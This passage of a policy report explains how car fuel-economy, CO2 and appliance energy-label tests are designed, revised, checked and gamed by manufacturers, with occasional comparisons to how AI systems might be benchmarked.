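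The weights reflect assumptions about how people drive, and EPA had to correct some of them before the rule was final. It had assumed that a running engine's fuel use rises in a straight line as the temperature falls from 75 to 20°F. Tests at 50°F showed a curve instead, and EPA lowered the weight on the 20°F result from 0.30 to 0.18. It also raised its estimate of the average city trip from 3.5 to 4.1 miles, based on records of 668,000 trips in Atlanta. Trip length matters because an engine burns extra fuel when it starts, and a longer trip spreads that fuel over more miles.

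Honda objected that the three added tests were too extreme. It argued that using them to estimate fuel use in milder conditions was worse than assuming that all cars respond alike. EPA replied that drivers do encounter all the conditions in these tests, that Honda had supplied no data, and that results at 20 and 75°F together predict fuel use at 50°F better than the 75°F result alone. EPA's argument seems stronger, because a rare, hard condition doesn't distort a test if it is weighted by how often it occurs, and leaving it out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

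Some conditions are hard to reproduce on rollers, including hills, wind, rough roads, snow, soft tyres and heavy loads. EPA deducts a further 9.5 percent from every car's fuel-economy figure to account for them. The agency still uses a flat cut, but now only for conditions it has no practical way to measure.

Running all five tests on every model would have been expensive, and EPA offered a shortcut. It applied the five-test formula to 615 recent vehicles and fitted a curve that predicts the outcome from the two old tests. Manufacturers could use the curve for any model from 2008 to 2010, and afterwards for models where the full method was unlikely to give a much different answer. The equations for 2008 were:

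city label = 1 ÷ (0.003259 + 1.1805 ÷ raw city mpg)

highway label = 1 ÷ (0.001376 + 1.3466 ÷ raw highway mpg)

The sums in brackets are in gallons per mile. In the city equation, the first term adds the same amount to every car's fuel use, about a third of a gallon per 100 miles, much as an air conditioner might. The second term raises the fuel use measured in the test by 18 percent. The same car that scored 30 mpg for the city and 40 for the highway in the raw tests got 27 and 31 under the 1984 factors, and gets 23.5 and 28.5 under these equations.

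The fixed term reduces the mileage of efficient cars by a larger percentage. A truck with a raw city score of 15 mpg loses 19 percent, while a car with a raw score of 60 mpg loses 27 percent. Under the full five-test method, EPA expected the city mileage on labels to fall by about 12 percent on average and by 20 to 30 percent for most hybrids. The old labels had shown buyers too large a difference in mileage between hybrids and ordinary cars.

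### Comparing cars and predicting fuel use

EPA intended the label to let buyers compare cars and to give them a reasonable estimate of the mileage they can expect. It admitted that the label had generally been useful for comparing cars but less useful for predicting mileage. These purposes conflict to some extent, because a fair comparison requires testing every car under identical conditions, while a good prediction depends on the conditions of a particular driver. Someone who makes short winter trips in Minnesota will get lower mileage than the label says, however often EPA revises it. AI benchmark scores have the same two uses, since a deployer wants to know both which system is better and how many errors its staff will have to correct.

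Several organisations had begun publishing mileage figures from real roads, but EPA declined to do the same because the driver, traffic and weather change the result from one run to the next. If one car beats another by a few percent on the road, the difference may come only from those conditions. Repeatable tests also let EPA check the manufacturers, who do much of the testing themselves. Because EPA can rerun a test and expect the same result, it could establish in 2012 that Hyundai and Kia had overstated their mileage.

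EPA's compromise was to use evidence from real roads to choose the test conditions and weights, but to measure in a laboratory. This seems the most useful idea in the rule, because it means a test can be realistic and still be the same for every product.

Keeping such a test realistic takes continuing work. EPA said it would evaluate the method every several years, such as every five, and invited others to send in fuel data from customers' cars. It warned that fuel data alone could show only whether the labels were accurate. To correct the weights, the agency would also need to know how people were driving at the time. Similarly, if deployers of an AI system reported a success rate well below the published one, testers would know that something was wrong, but they would need records of the tasks to know what to change in the test.

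The new label did not change manufacturers' legal obligations. US law requires the government to use the 1975 test procedures, or equivalent ones, when it checks whether passenger cars meet its fleet-wide fuel-economy standards. The same car therefore has one fuel-economy figure for buyers and a higher one for regulators. Having two figures is untidy, but it let EPA lower the one on the label without pushing any manufacturer below its standard.

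### Mileage in advertisements

Even with an accurate label on the car window, a manufacturer could advertise a higher mileage figure on television. The FTC has had a guide on mileage advertising since 1975. Under the current version, advertisers that make mileage claims should give the EPA estimate, identify it as such, and match it to the claim, so a highway estimate can't support a claim about city driving. They may quote a result from another test only if the EPA figure is substantially more prominent and they explain where the other figure came from and how that test differed. The FTC can pursue advertisers that depart from the guide under the general ban on deceptive advertising, though the guide itself isn't law.

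Such a guide depends on an official figure. When the FTC challenged Workado's accuracy claim, there was no standard figure it could say the company should have quoted.

### Europe's old and new tests

European regulators rate cars by the carbon dioxide (CO2) they emit per kilometre. For a given fuel, this is equivalent to rating fuel consumption, because each litre burned produces a fixed amount of CO2. Until 2017, regulators used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a 20-minute laboratory drive with gentle acceleration, long stretches at steady speed and an average speed of about 34 km/h.

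For cars first registered in 2001, emissions on the road averaged only 4 percent above the official figure. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, puts the gap at about 37 percent by 2016. These percentages measure extra fuel, so they look larger than the American deductions, which measure lost mileage. A car that burns 37 percent more fuel than advertised gets 73 percent of its advertised mileage (1/1.37), a shortfall of 27 percent.

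Between 2009 and 2020, average official emissions from new cars fell by 26 percent, but real emissions fell by only 12 percent, so much of the apparent progress was false. The gap grew partly because manufacturers had become better at exploiting loose rules in the old procedure. If it had stayed at 37 percent, buyers would still have underestimated their fuel bills, but they could have seen whether cars were improving.

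The replacement, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. The test drive lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 km, about twice the old distance, with harder acceleration and a top speed of 131 km/h. Officials didn't expect it to close the gap with real emissions completely. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) explains that real emissions had grown to about 40 percent above the NEDC figure, and that the WLTP figure for an engine-powered car was on average 21 percent above it. Dividing 1.40 by 1.21 gives 1.16, so the Commission expected a remaining gap of about 16 percent, which it attributed to factors that a laboratory can't fully replicate. EPA deducts 9.5 percent for such factors, but official European figures include no equivalent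 deduction.

### Fuel meters in customers' cars

Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have needed an on-board meter that records total fuel used and distance driven. Some cars transmit the readings to the manufacturer. For the others, a garage reads the meter during a repair or service, unless the owner refuses. Since May 2023, national authorities have also collected readings at roadworthiness inspections. Checking a product's declared values by measuring it after sale, while customers use it, is called in-use monitoring. The European Environment Agency (EEA) reports that the latest European dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024.

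Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023. For cars without a plug, the average gap was 18 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2023. In their second source, Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their own fuel and mileage, the gap was only 11 to 12 percent. The reasons for the difference are uncertain, but Díaz and colleagues think ownership probably explains much of it. Most Spritmonitor users drive private cars, while company cars make up about 60 percent of new registrations in Europe, and earlier studies put the gap for company cars about 8 percentage points higher.

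The choice of source matters for judging the new test. The 37 percent gap of 2016 and the 19 percent gap of 2023 can't be compared directly, because no meters existed in 2016 and the two figures come from different kinds of evidence. The drivers' logs allow a fairer comparison. For cars registered in 2018, they show a gap of 30 percent against the old test and about 8 percent against the new one. By that measure the new test was a bigger improvement than the meter readings suggest, though the gap has since risen to about 12 percent.

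Even millions of meter readings can mislead if the cars that report are not representative. The Commission's first batch covered 617,194 cars, about 7 percent of those registered in 2021, and put the gap for petrol and diesel cars at 21 percent. Ford's main European company and Mercedes-Benz supplied over 40 percent of the batch, and its petrol and diesel cars were about 7 percent heavier than the average for such cars that year. Díaz and colleagues had about six times as many cars from the same year, weighted each model by its sales, and got 18 percent. Weighting matters most when few cars have reported. In the 2023 data, which covered 13 percent of registrations, the unweighted average was about 23 percent, and weighting lowered it to 19 percent. Any scheme that gathers AI performance data from deployers would face the same problem, because the first deployers to report are unlikely to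 be typical.

The meters also show that the gap between official and actual consumption varies by make. From 2021 to 2023, it averaged 9 percent for Toyota and 26 percent for Renault. At those averages, if a Toyota and a Renault both have an official consumption of 5 litres per 100 km, drivers will use about 5.5 litres in the Toyota and 6.3 in the Renault. Some of that difference may come from who buys each make and how they drive, but a buyer comparing the official figures would expect the two cars to be equally economical.

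The effect on climate policy is even larger. Average official emissions from new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15 percent, mostly because more people bought electric cars. Among cars with exhaust emissions, the official average fell by 16 percent and the real one by 1 percent. EU law requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it can use meter readings to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030, so that a growing gap would count against the manufacturer. Díaz and colleagues think this could start as early as 2027.

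### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains, and an engine for when the battery runs down. A laboratory can measure its emissions in each mode. But an official figure for the whole car also depends on how much of its driving will be in each mode, which no laboratory can measure. Regulators therefore assume a share of distance driven mainly on the battery, called the utility factor:

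official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

Suppose a car emits 150 g/km on its engine and nothing on its battery. With a utility factor of 84 percent, its official figure is 0.16 × 150, or 24 g/km. With a factor of 30 percent, it is 0.70 × 150, or 105 g/km. The official figure more than quadruples with the same laboratory measurements, because it depends on how much of the distance the owner is assumed to drive on battery.

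The assumed share depends on the car's electric range. Ariadne's *Real-world Fuel Consumption and Potential Future Regulation of Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicles*, from a German research project on energy policy, sets out the calculation, which has this form:

utility factor = 1 − exp(−[c₁(x/d) + c₂(x/d)² + … + c₁₀(x/d)¹⁰])

Here x is the electric range in kilometres, c₁ to c₁₀ are fixed constants, and d is a distance that sets how quickly the assumed share rises with range. The original value of d was 800 km, on the assumption that owners start every day of driving with a full battery. In 2023 the EU decided to raise d in two steps, to 2,200 km from 2025 and to 4,260 km in what people usually call the 2027 correction. For a car with an electric range of 80 km that emits 150 g/km on its engine, the effect would be:

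| Rule | Value of d | Assumed electric share | Official CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 800 km | 86% | 20 g/km |
| From 2025 | 2,200 km | 59% | 62 g/km |
| 2027 correction | 4,260 km | 38% | 93 g/km |

Data from the meters show why officials wanted a correction. In Ariadne's analysis of about 850,000 plug-in hybrids, the cars drove on average 42 percent of their distance in the mode that runs down the battery, but only 31 percent with the engine off. The figures differ because the engine often starts while the battery still has charge, particularly in powerful cars.

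Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 g/km on the road, six times the official 24 g/km. These figures come from meters in 220,000 cars and appear in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by Transport & Environment (T&E), a group that campaigns for cleaner transport. Conventional cars averaged 169 g/km, so plug-in hybrids emitted 14 percent less. In the previous year's data, plug-in hybrids averaged 138 g/km on the road and 28 g/km in the test. All of these cars predate the 2025 step, and the ratio should be smaller for cars rated under the newer rule.

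The utility factor is the largest error but probably not the only one. If all 145 grams came from the 69 percent of distance driven with the engine running, a typical plug-in hybrid would emit about 210 g/km over that distance, well above the 150 in the example. This calculation is rough because the two numbers come from different years. But it is consistent with T&E's *Still smoking* (October 2026), which argues that the market has shifted towards heavier, more powerful models whose electric motors are too weak to power the car alone.

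### The dispute over the 2027 correction

In Europe the official figure is also used to decide whether a manufacturer must pay a penalty. Average emissions from new cars must not exceed 93.6 g/km from 2025 to 2029, with each manufacturer's target adjusted around that figure. A manufacturer that misses its target pays €95 per excess g/km for every car registered. For a manufacturer that sells a million cars a year, a tenth of them plug-in hybrids like the one in the table, cutting the assumed electric share for those hybrids from 59 to 38 percent would raise average emissions by about 3 g/km. If the manufacturer had only just been meeting its target, it would then owe nearly €300 million a year without having changed a single car. EPA's revision of the American label did not expose manufacturers to such penalties.

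Källenius and Zink (2026), who head the European associations of car makers and parts suppliers, put the industry's case in *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, a letter to the Commission's president. They argue that the technology is improving, since the average electric range of new plug-in hybrids reached 78 km in 2024, about 10 km more than the year before, and some models now exceed 100 km. They also argue that electric driving depends on charging points and electricity prices. The electric share runs from about 15 percent in Romania to almost 50 percent in Scandinavia, so they would rather see better charging than rules that penalise the car. They warn that the correction would push most plug-in hybrids above 50 g/km, the limit for various incentives, when the industry is already losing jobs and has invested billions.

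The formula already gives a higher electric share to cars with longer ranges, which weakens the point about range. T&E found that, among models that manufacturers upgraded, longer range offset three-quarters of the 2025 step's increase in official emissions. Average real emissions also rose from the 2023 to the 2024 cars despite the improvements, though early meter readings may not represent all cars sold.

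The argument about charging is stronger. A manufacturer can't make its customers plug in, and it seems harsh to fine a company for their habits. The share of electric driving also varies between countries, so a single European figure will be wrong for most drivers. But the example car emits about 128 g/km with a 15 percent electric share and 75 g/km with a 50 percent share, and both are higher than the 62 g/km it gets under the 2025 rule. A figure that assumes a high electric share will mislead buyers and overstate the fall in emissions, whoever is to blame for the low share. Jobs and investment may be good reasons to relax the target or delay the penalties, but they don't affect how much CO2 the cars emit. Ariadne judges the planned correction to be about the right size and thinks further slight adjustments may be needed.

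The correction was due to take effect on 29 November 2026. The day before, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), the Commission proposed to postpone it until January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. The Commission said this would give manufacturers a chance to invest in better cars and would encourage longer ranges. Germany's car industry association welcomed the decision, while T&E had argued against any such delay. The delay would apply retroactively from 29 November, but either the member states or the European Parliament may still object. The Commission says it will update the utility factor regularly from 2030, using data from real driving.

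## How are appliance energy labels tested, checked and rescaled?

An air conditioner's electricity use depends on the house it cools, as a car's fuel use depends on the driver, so appliance regulators face the same choice as car regulators between realistic and repeatable tests. They also have far more products to check, most of them too cheap to justify much testing.

### How realistic a test has to be

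US law says an appliance test must measure energy use during a "representative average use cycle or period of use" and must not be "unduly burdensome to conduct". The Department of Energy decides what counts as representative.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2017), a rule on central air conditioners and heat pumps, explains that the law requires manufacturers to use the official test to show that a product meets the minimum efficiency standard and to support any other claim about its efficiency. (The FTC's guide on mileage advertising gives car makers more freedom.) At least every seven years, the department must review each test and either amend it or announce that it won't. When it amends a test, it must determine how much the change would alter products' measured efficiency.

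The same rule changed the air-conditioner test to make it more representative. Most central air conditioners in American homes send cooled air through ducts, and the more the ducts resist the flow, the more electricity the fan uses. The old test required a resistance, measured as pressure in inches of water, of at least 0.10 for small units, 0.15 for medium ones and 0.20 for large ones. The department collected 20 field studies from 1995 to 2007, with 1,010 assessments of systems in people's homes, and estimated how much dirty filters and coils add to the resistance. It concluded that resistance in real homes was about 0.50, and the new test uses that value for all conventional units. At a given airflow, the fan of a small unit now does five times as much work against duct resistance as it did at the old minimum.

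The department also renamed the rating from SEER (seasonal energy efficiency ratio) to SEER2, because the same machine would now score differently. The ratio is the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses.

Carrier, Lennox and other large manufacturers supported the change. One company, First Co., objected to the separate value of 0.30 for units that hang on a wall or ceiling. These units have short ducts, and First Co. wanted a value no higher than 0.20, partly because 0.30 would lower its products' ratings. The department kept 0.30, which other makers of such units had recommended, and said it would allow for the lower ratings when it set the minimum standard. That seems the right way to handle such complaints, because a test should measure what a product does, and regulators can decide separately what is good enough. Europe's dispute over plug-in hybrids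 is hard to settle largely because measuring more accurately there also tightens manufacturers' targets.

In June 2010 the Department of Energy left the duct values unchanged because it had no agreed replacements. It published new values in January 2017 and made them compulsory in January 2023, when the newest of the field studies was more than 15 years old. The department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2025) has since updated the test again but kept SEER2.

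### The vacuum-cleaner label

In Europe, a similar requirement for realism ended the energy label for vacuum cleaners. The European Commission adopted the labelling rules in May 2013, and manufacturers had to supply the labels from September 2014. Laboratories had to test each cleaner with an empty dust container. The Commission knew this was a weak point, because the rules also required it to review within five years whether testing with a partly full container was feasible.

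Dyson, a British company that makes bagless vacuum cleaners, sued in October 2013. Cleaners can lose suction as they fill with dust. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Dyson v Commission* (2018), Dyson argued that testing them empty therefore misleads buyers and gives manufacturers no reason to fix the problem. Dyson had a commercial interest in the outcome, and it maintains that the label overstated the efficiency of cleaners with bags and cost it sales.

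The Commission argued that the test had to be repeatable. It said that studies by Cenelec, a European standards body, had all found that only a test with an empty vacuum cleaner gave comparable results in different laboratories. Dyson replied that several laboratories had already tried a test with dust and reproduced the results.

The General Court of the European Union (2015) dismissed Dyson's case. In May 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned part of that judgment and sent the case back. Under the EU's 2010 directive on energy labels, buyers were to get information about consumption "during use", which the Court of Justice held meant actual use. A lawful test therefore had to be done with the dust container filled to some level, and its results had to be scientifically valid and accurate. In November 2018 the General Court ruled that the test failed the first condition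 because the container was empty, so it did not need to consider the second. The judges added that if no test with dust was good enough, the Commission could have proposed a change to the directive. They annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on the test with an empty container.

The European Commission was still preparing a replacement label in June 2026, according to its *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026). Dyson's complaint was reasonable, since vacuum cleaners that clog at different rates can change rank once in use. But it's hard to see how buyers gained from having no label for more than seven years.

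The American wording seems safer because it lets a regulator weigh realism against how hard the test is to run. A law that only required AI developers to report "realistic" performance would invite similar lawsuits from developers whose products did badly in the official test.

### Why A+++ became a B

Graded labels go out of date as products improve. The 2010 directive kept the A to G scale but allowed the Commission to add A+, A++ and A+++ at the top as technology advanced. It normally limited a label to seven classes, so on a scale from A+++ to D, an A was only the fourth-best grade. The directive allowed no class above A+++, so more and more products reached that class as they improved, and buyers could no longer tell from the grade which of them was best.

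A 2017 regulation restored the A to G scale. The Commission must now set the thresholds so that it expects no product to earn an A when a new label is introduced and at least ten years to pass before most models do. New labels for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions reached shops in March 2021, and labels for light bulbs followed in September. An unchanged product could go from A+++ to B or C under the new label.

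Old and new grades are rarely comparable because the Commission often changed the test and the calculation as well as the thresholds. Converting an old A+++ into a new letter usually requires testing the product again.

The Commission's forecasts of progress have been accurate for some products, including refrigerators and dishwashers, but not for others. Within six years of the review, 90 percent of the washing machine models in the EU's database had reached class A, which makes the grade almost useless for choosing between them. Televisions and monitors improved more slowly than expected, and a quarter of models are in class G, perhaps because buyers and manufacturers prefer large, sharp screens. The label also shows consumption in kilowatt-hours, which remains useful however many models share a class.

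The changeover also causes some confusion. For four months, manufacturers must supply both labels with each product, and shops then have 14 working days to replace the ones on display. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let shops keep selling products with the old label for 12 months after the official date. This would be easier for retailers, but buyers could see two incompatible scales side by side for a year.

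ENERGY STAR, the American label for efficient products, is pass/fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*, officials may review the requirements for appliances every three years, or once qualifying products have about 35 percent of the market. Unlike a fixed date, a market-share trigger adjusts to how quickly products improve. But it requires sales data, which EU law doesn't oblige manufacturers to provide for each model.

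Each of the EU labels revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and then about two more to reach the shops. Officials had to study the market, develop a test, consult industry and governments, assess the likely effects and give the European Parliament and member states a chance to object. Later revisions have tended to be slower. The European Commission attributes this to work on its database, court cases, the pandemic and the energy crisis, among other things. By June 2026 it had revised only six of the 15 existing labels, though the last of the legal deadlines had passed in August 2025. AI developers release new models every few months, so a test that took five years to revise would be badly out of date for most of the time it was in use.

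### Checking the declared values

Most appliance makers in the EU test their own products and declare the results. Only boilers require an outside certifier. The system therefore relies on market surveillance, in which national authorities inspect products on sale. (They also have to watch for appliances altered to do well in the test, a problem that the EU-funded ANTICSS project investigated.)

A laboratory that retests a product rarely gets exactly the declared value, because instruments and individual appliances vary. EU rules therefore allow a tolerance. If the tolerance were 10 percent, a refrigerator declared at 100 kilowatt-hours a year would pass at 109 and fail at 111.

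Laboratory tests typically cost between €1,000 and €10,000 per model, so authorities do few of them. Germany inspected 73,000 products in 2024 and some countries inspected fewer than 100, but most of these inspections covered only documents. From 2017 to the end of 2025, member states recorded 3,147 in-depth inspections under the labelling law, and some of those were also document checks. That is very roughly one for every 600 models in the EU's database.

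The tests that do take place find many failures. In one project, 24 national authorities had 265 products tested in laboratories, and 43 percent had energy results outside the tolerance. The authorities chose products they suspected, which finds more failures per euro but can't show what share of all products would fail, so nobody has a good estimate for the EU as a whole. A regulator that wanted to know how often AI developers overstate their results would have to test at least some systems at random.

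Since 2019 manufacturers have also had to enter new models in the European Product Registry for Energy Labelling (EPREL) before selling them. Anyone can look up the declared values in the public part, which buyers usually reach through a code on the label. A restricted part holds technical documents for the authorities. National authorities say the registry saves them time. It now covers about two million models, including tyres, and had 6.6 million visits in 2025, but few members of the public or government purchasers know about it.

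The Commission expected to spend €3 million setting up EPREL and €300,000 a year running it. By 2024 it had spent €9.5 million in total, and the annual budget had risen to €1.9 million, which is still only about €1 per model. The effect on manufacturers is less clear, since 38 percent of the suppliers surveyed said their compliance costs had risen since 2019 and 28 percent said they had fallen.

### The gas-powered alarm clock

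ENERGY STAR also relied on manufacturers' word until an undercover test showed how little checking took place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). All four became partners within two weeks, then applied for certification of 20 invented products.

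Fifteen of the fake products won certification. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was an air cleaner, shown on the company's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. Officials queried a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20 percent more efficient than any rival, but they accepted an email from the fake company confirming the figure. Real businesses soon contacted the fake manufacturers, hoping to buy from them.

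Officials rejected only two products, a fan and a light bulb, and never answered about the other three. Both rejected products belonged to categories that required outside verification, and officials followed up on that requirement each time. The institute that had supposedly tested the fan had no record of the product. Requiring an independent test achieves very little unless someone confirms that it happened. The air cleaner also had to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials took the company's word that it did.

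The agencies running the programme pointed out that they also tested some products after sale, and that manufacturers reported each other's false claims. GAO didn't examine either safeguard. There was some evidence that manufacturers did report each other, since competitors' complaints had led the Department of Energy to question how LG tested certain refrigerators. But such complaints come only after people have bought the product.

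ENERGY STAR has required outside certification since 2011. Before a manufacturer can use the label, a laboratory recognised by EPA must test the product and a separate certification body must review the results, as ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification* explains. Certifiers also retest products already on sale. In many categories they must cover at least 10 percent of models, according to ENERGY STAR. EPA may choose up to half of the products to be retested, and the certifier picks the rest at random.

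EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that 94 percent of the 1,218 models retested in 2023 complied. EPA disqualified 74 models that year, 45 of them lighting products, though some had failed tests in earlier years. The American 6 percent failure rate isn't directly comparable to the European 43 percent, because the European authorities picked suspicious products and the two schemes test for different things. The American sample wasn't purely random either, but its failure rate is a much closer estimate of the rate for the whole market, and it suggests that outside certification works reasonably well.

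### Whether labels change what people buy

For its June 2026 report, the Commission ordered a survey of 20,073 people in ten EU countries who had bought one to three types of labelled product in the previous two years. More than 90 percent said the label was easy to understand, and 62 percent had used its main energy information. Among buyers who had seen the label, about 90 percent of those buying washing machines and other white goods said they used it in choosing, compared with 70 percent of those buying televisions and monitors, where people also care about screen size and resolution.

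These answers probably overstate the label's influence. People may misremember what they looked at in a shop a year ago, and some will want to seem responsible. The survey also can't show what respondents would have bought without a label.

Evidence from markets is more convincing, but there is less of it. Anne Kesselring's *Energy labels in the European Union* (2025), cited by the European Commission, found that the label shifts purchases towards efficient products. Much of the change came from competition between manufacturers, which lowered prices as more of them offered products in the higher classes. A label can therefore benefit people who never read it, as long as manufacturers think that enough other buyers do.

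The Commission also cites Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), who found that the rescaled label made people willing to pay more for top-rated refrigerators than the old label did. The paper appeared in the same year as the new label, so it can hardly draw on many purchases made under it, although the Commission describes it as research on actual market data. Showing people both labels at once did not raise what they would pay, which is a reason to keep changeovers short.

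Labels also operate alongside minimum efficiency requirements, so their own effect is hard to isolate. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2021 that the two together generally double or triple the rate at which new models improve. The Commission estimates that they cut the average EU household's energy bill by about €317 in 2024 and that labels accounted for about 27 percent of the savings, which would be roughly €86 per household. Most of the rest came from the minimum requirements, which keep the least efficient products off the market.

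## How did manufacturers game the car and appliance tests?

A better test result brings a manufacturer more sales and, under many rules, lower taxes or penalties, even if the product hasn't improved. Car and appliance makers have raised their results by picking flattering measurements, exploiting loose rules, programming products to detect a test and giving laboratories special instructions. Only some of this was illegal. Regulators can catch flattering measurements by repeating the official test, but they need a different test to catch products built to do well in it.

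### Choosing the best measurements

When a laboratory tests a car on rollers, the rollers have to resist the wheels as strongly as air and friction would on a road. This resistance is called the car's road load, and the manufacturer supplies the figure. To measure it, a driver gets the car up to speed on an outdoor track, puts it in neutral and lets it coast while instruments record how quickly it slows. If the declared road load is too low, the rollers resist the wheels too weakly and the car burns less fuel in the laboratory than it would on the road, even if the technicians do everything else correctly.

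In 2012 EPA ran its own coastdown tests on cars from many manufacturers and found that some Hyundai and Kia models had a higher road load than the companies had declared. EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) describes the likely causes. The companies tested only at temperatures where their cars coasted farther, prepared the tyres for the best results, and in some cases relied mostly on runs with a tailwind. They also chose favourable results from a large number of tests instead of taking the average.

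Choosing the lowest result instead of the average can make a big difference by itself. Suppose repeated measurements of one car's road load have a standard deviation of 3 percent. The average of ten runs will nearly always be within 2 percent of the true value, but the lowest of the ten will typically be 4 to 5 percent too low, even though every run was genuine.

In November 2012, Hyundai and Kia lowered the mileage ratings of about 900,000 vehicles, 35 percent of the 2011 to 2013 models they had sold in the United States. According to Gardner Business Media's *Hyundai, Kia Overstated Fuel Economy Claims*, the combined city and highway rating fell by 1 mpg for about 580,000 of them, by 2 mpg for 240,000 and by 3 or 4 mpg for 80,000. The average across both companies' 2012 cars fell only from 27 to 26 mpg, but the errors were uneven enough to mislead people comparing cars. EPA's *Fuel Economy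 Label Updates* lists a Kia Soul whose highway rating fell from 34 to 28 mpg and a Kia Sportage whose highway rating fell from 32 to 30, so a buyer who chose that Soul over that Sportage for its highway mileage got the car with the lower mileage.

Hyundai and Kia paid owners for the extra fuel, plus 15 percent for the inconvenience. In 2014 they agreed to pay the government a $100 million penalty, the largest under the Clean Air Act until then. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*, they also gave up emission credits worth over $200 million and agreed to spend about $50 million to prevent a repeat. Until they had reformed their testing, a separate team had to audit their cars without access to the original test data, which kept the auditors from steering towards the expected results.

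In the settlement agreement (EPA 2014), the companies denied the violations and admitted no liability. In 2012, they had blamed "procedural errors". Hyundai (2014) admitted one data processing error but argued that its testing otherwise followed the rules, which gave manufacturers "broad latitude" over test conditions. It added that EPA had acknowledged for 30 years that coastdown results vary, and was still working on better guidance. But the California Air Resources Board's *Hyundai Kia Settlement* states that the companies' methods did not comply with the specified test procedures.

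Hyundai's defence is plausible for temperature, since an outdoor test has to allow some range of weather. It is much weaker for the choice of results, because the best of many runs isn't a fair estimate of a typical run, whatever weather the rules allow.

Other manufacturers have also declared road loads that were too low. Ford reported an error to EPA, and retesting cut the combined rating of the Lincoln MKZ hybrid from 45 to 38 mpg, a larger correction than any Hyundai or Kia model needed. A mistake can evidently mislead buyers as badly as selective testing, so regulators have reason to check results even from companies they trust. EPA independently tests about 15 percent of models each year.

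### Using slack in the rules

Europe's old test, the NEDC, gave manufacturers more freedom. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, summarise media and industry accounts of how manufacturers used it. Car makers paid the outside facilities that ran the tests. The rules didn't expressly forbid modifying the test car, so manufacturers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. Because the test always used the same speeds and accelerations, they could also tune an engine to be especially efficient at them. American rules were much more explicit about the condition of the test car.

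Manufacturers can exploit permitted tolerances in a similar way. A test procedure might allow any temperature within a range, because laboratories find it hard to hold one exact value. The range does little harm if laboratories end up at different points in it by chance. But if manufacturers always choose the favourable end, which the rules allow, they bias the result, and the effects of several tolerances compound. Five tolerances that each take 3 percent off a car's measured fuel use will together take off 14 percent (0.97⁵ = 0.86).

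A regulator can't easily punish this, but it can narrow the range, or adjust every result to the same standard conditions.

### Software that detects the test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect when they were in an official emissions test. The software, known as a defeat device, ran the pollution controls properly during the test and cut them back on the road. It hid the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rather than their fuel consumption. Regulators could not have caught this by repeating the laboratory test, because the cars passed it.

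Road tests exposed the device. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Two were Volkswagens, and both emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but regulators still found high emissions. In September 2015 the company admitted using the device, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

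Road tests are too variable for EPA's mileage label, but they are easily good enough to detect pollution at many times the limit.

The investigation also led to the discovery that some petrol cars from Volkswagen and its Audi, Bentley and Porsche brands had software that changed gear differently during the official test than in normal driving, which sometimes saved fuel in the test. The effect was small, and no car's combined rating fell by more than 1 mpg when EPA corrected the labels. But EPA didn't correct them until 2019, for cars going back to the 2013 model year.

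### Special instructions and rarely used modes

The Volkswagen scandal prompted the EU to fund ANTICSS, a project that looked for similar tricks in household appliances from 2018 to 2021. Its final report is Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021). The project consulted 278 experts from manufacturers, authorities, laboratories and consumer and environmental groups, and collected 39 suspected cases. It set aside 21 as duplicates or ordinary compliance questions, which left 18. Laboratories then tested 24 models, and 6 showed some kind of circumvention.

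The project classed only one of the six, a dishwasher, as outright circumvention. It called the other five borderline, because customers could in theory get the same benefit but rarely would. The researchers had deliberately picked suspicious products, so the result doesn't show how common these practices are.

The dishwasher's maker declared a capacity of 16 place settings. To fit them in, laboratories had to remove the third rack and split the cutlery basket in two, following instructions that the maker didn't give to customers. With everything left in place, the machine held 12. It used about the same energy and water per wash, so energy use per place setting rose by 29 percent and water use by 34 percent. Its energy class stayed at A+++, but the label also shows capacity. A family that relied on that figure would have to run the machine more often than expected.

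One oven's manual included a yoghurt recipe that required removing the shelf guides. Under the official procedure, laboratories had to remove any part that the manual treated as inessential before measuring the oven's volume. The recipe made the guides count as inessential, so laboratories measured 71 litres instead of the 62 available with the guides in place. The energy class takes volume into account, so the extra litres improved the oven's efficiency score by about 5 percent, but not enough to change its class. The project reported the case to the officials reviewing the oven rules, which led to work on an amendment.

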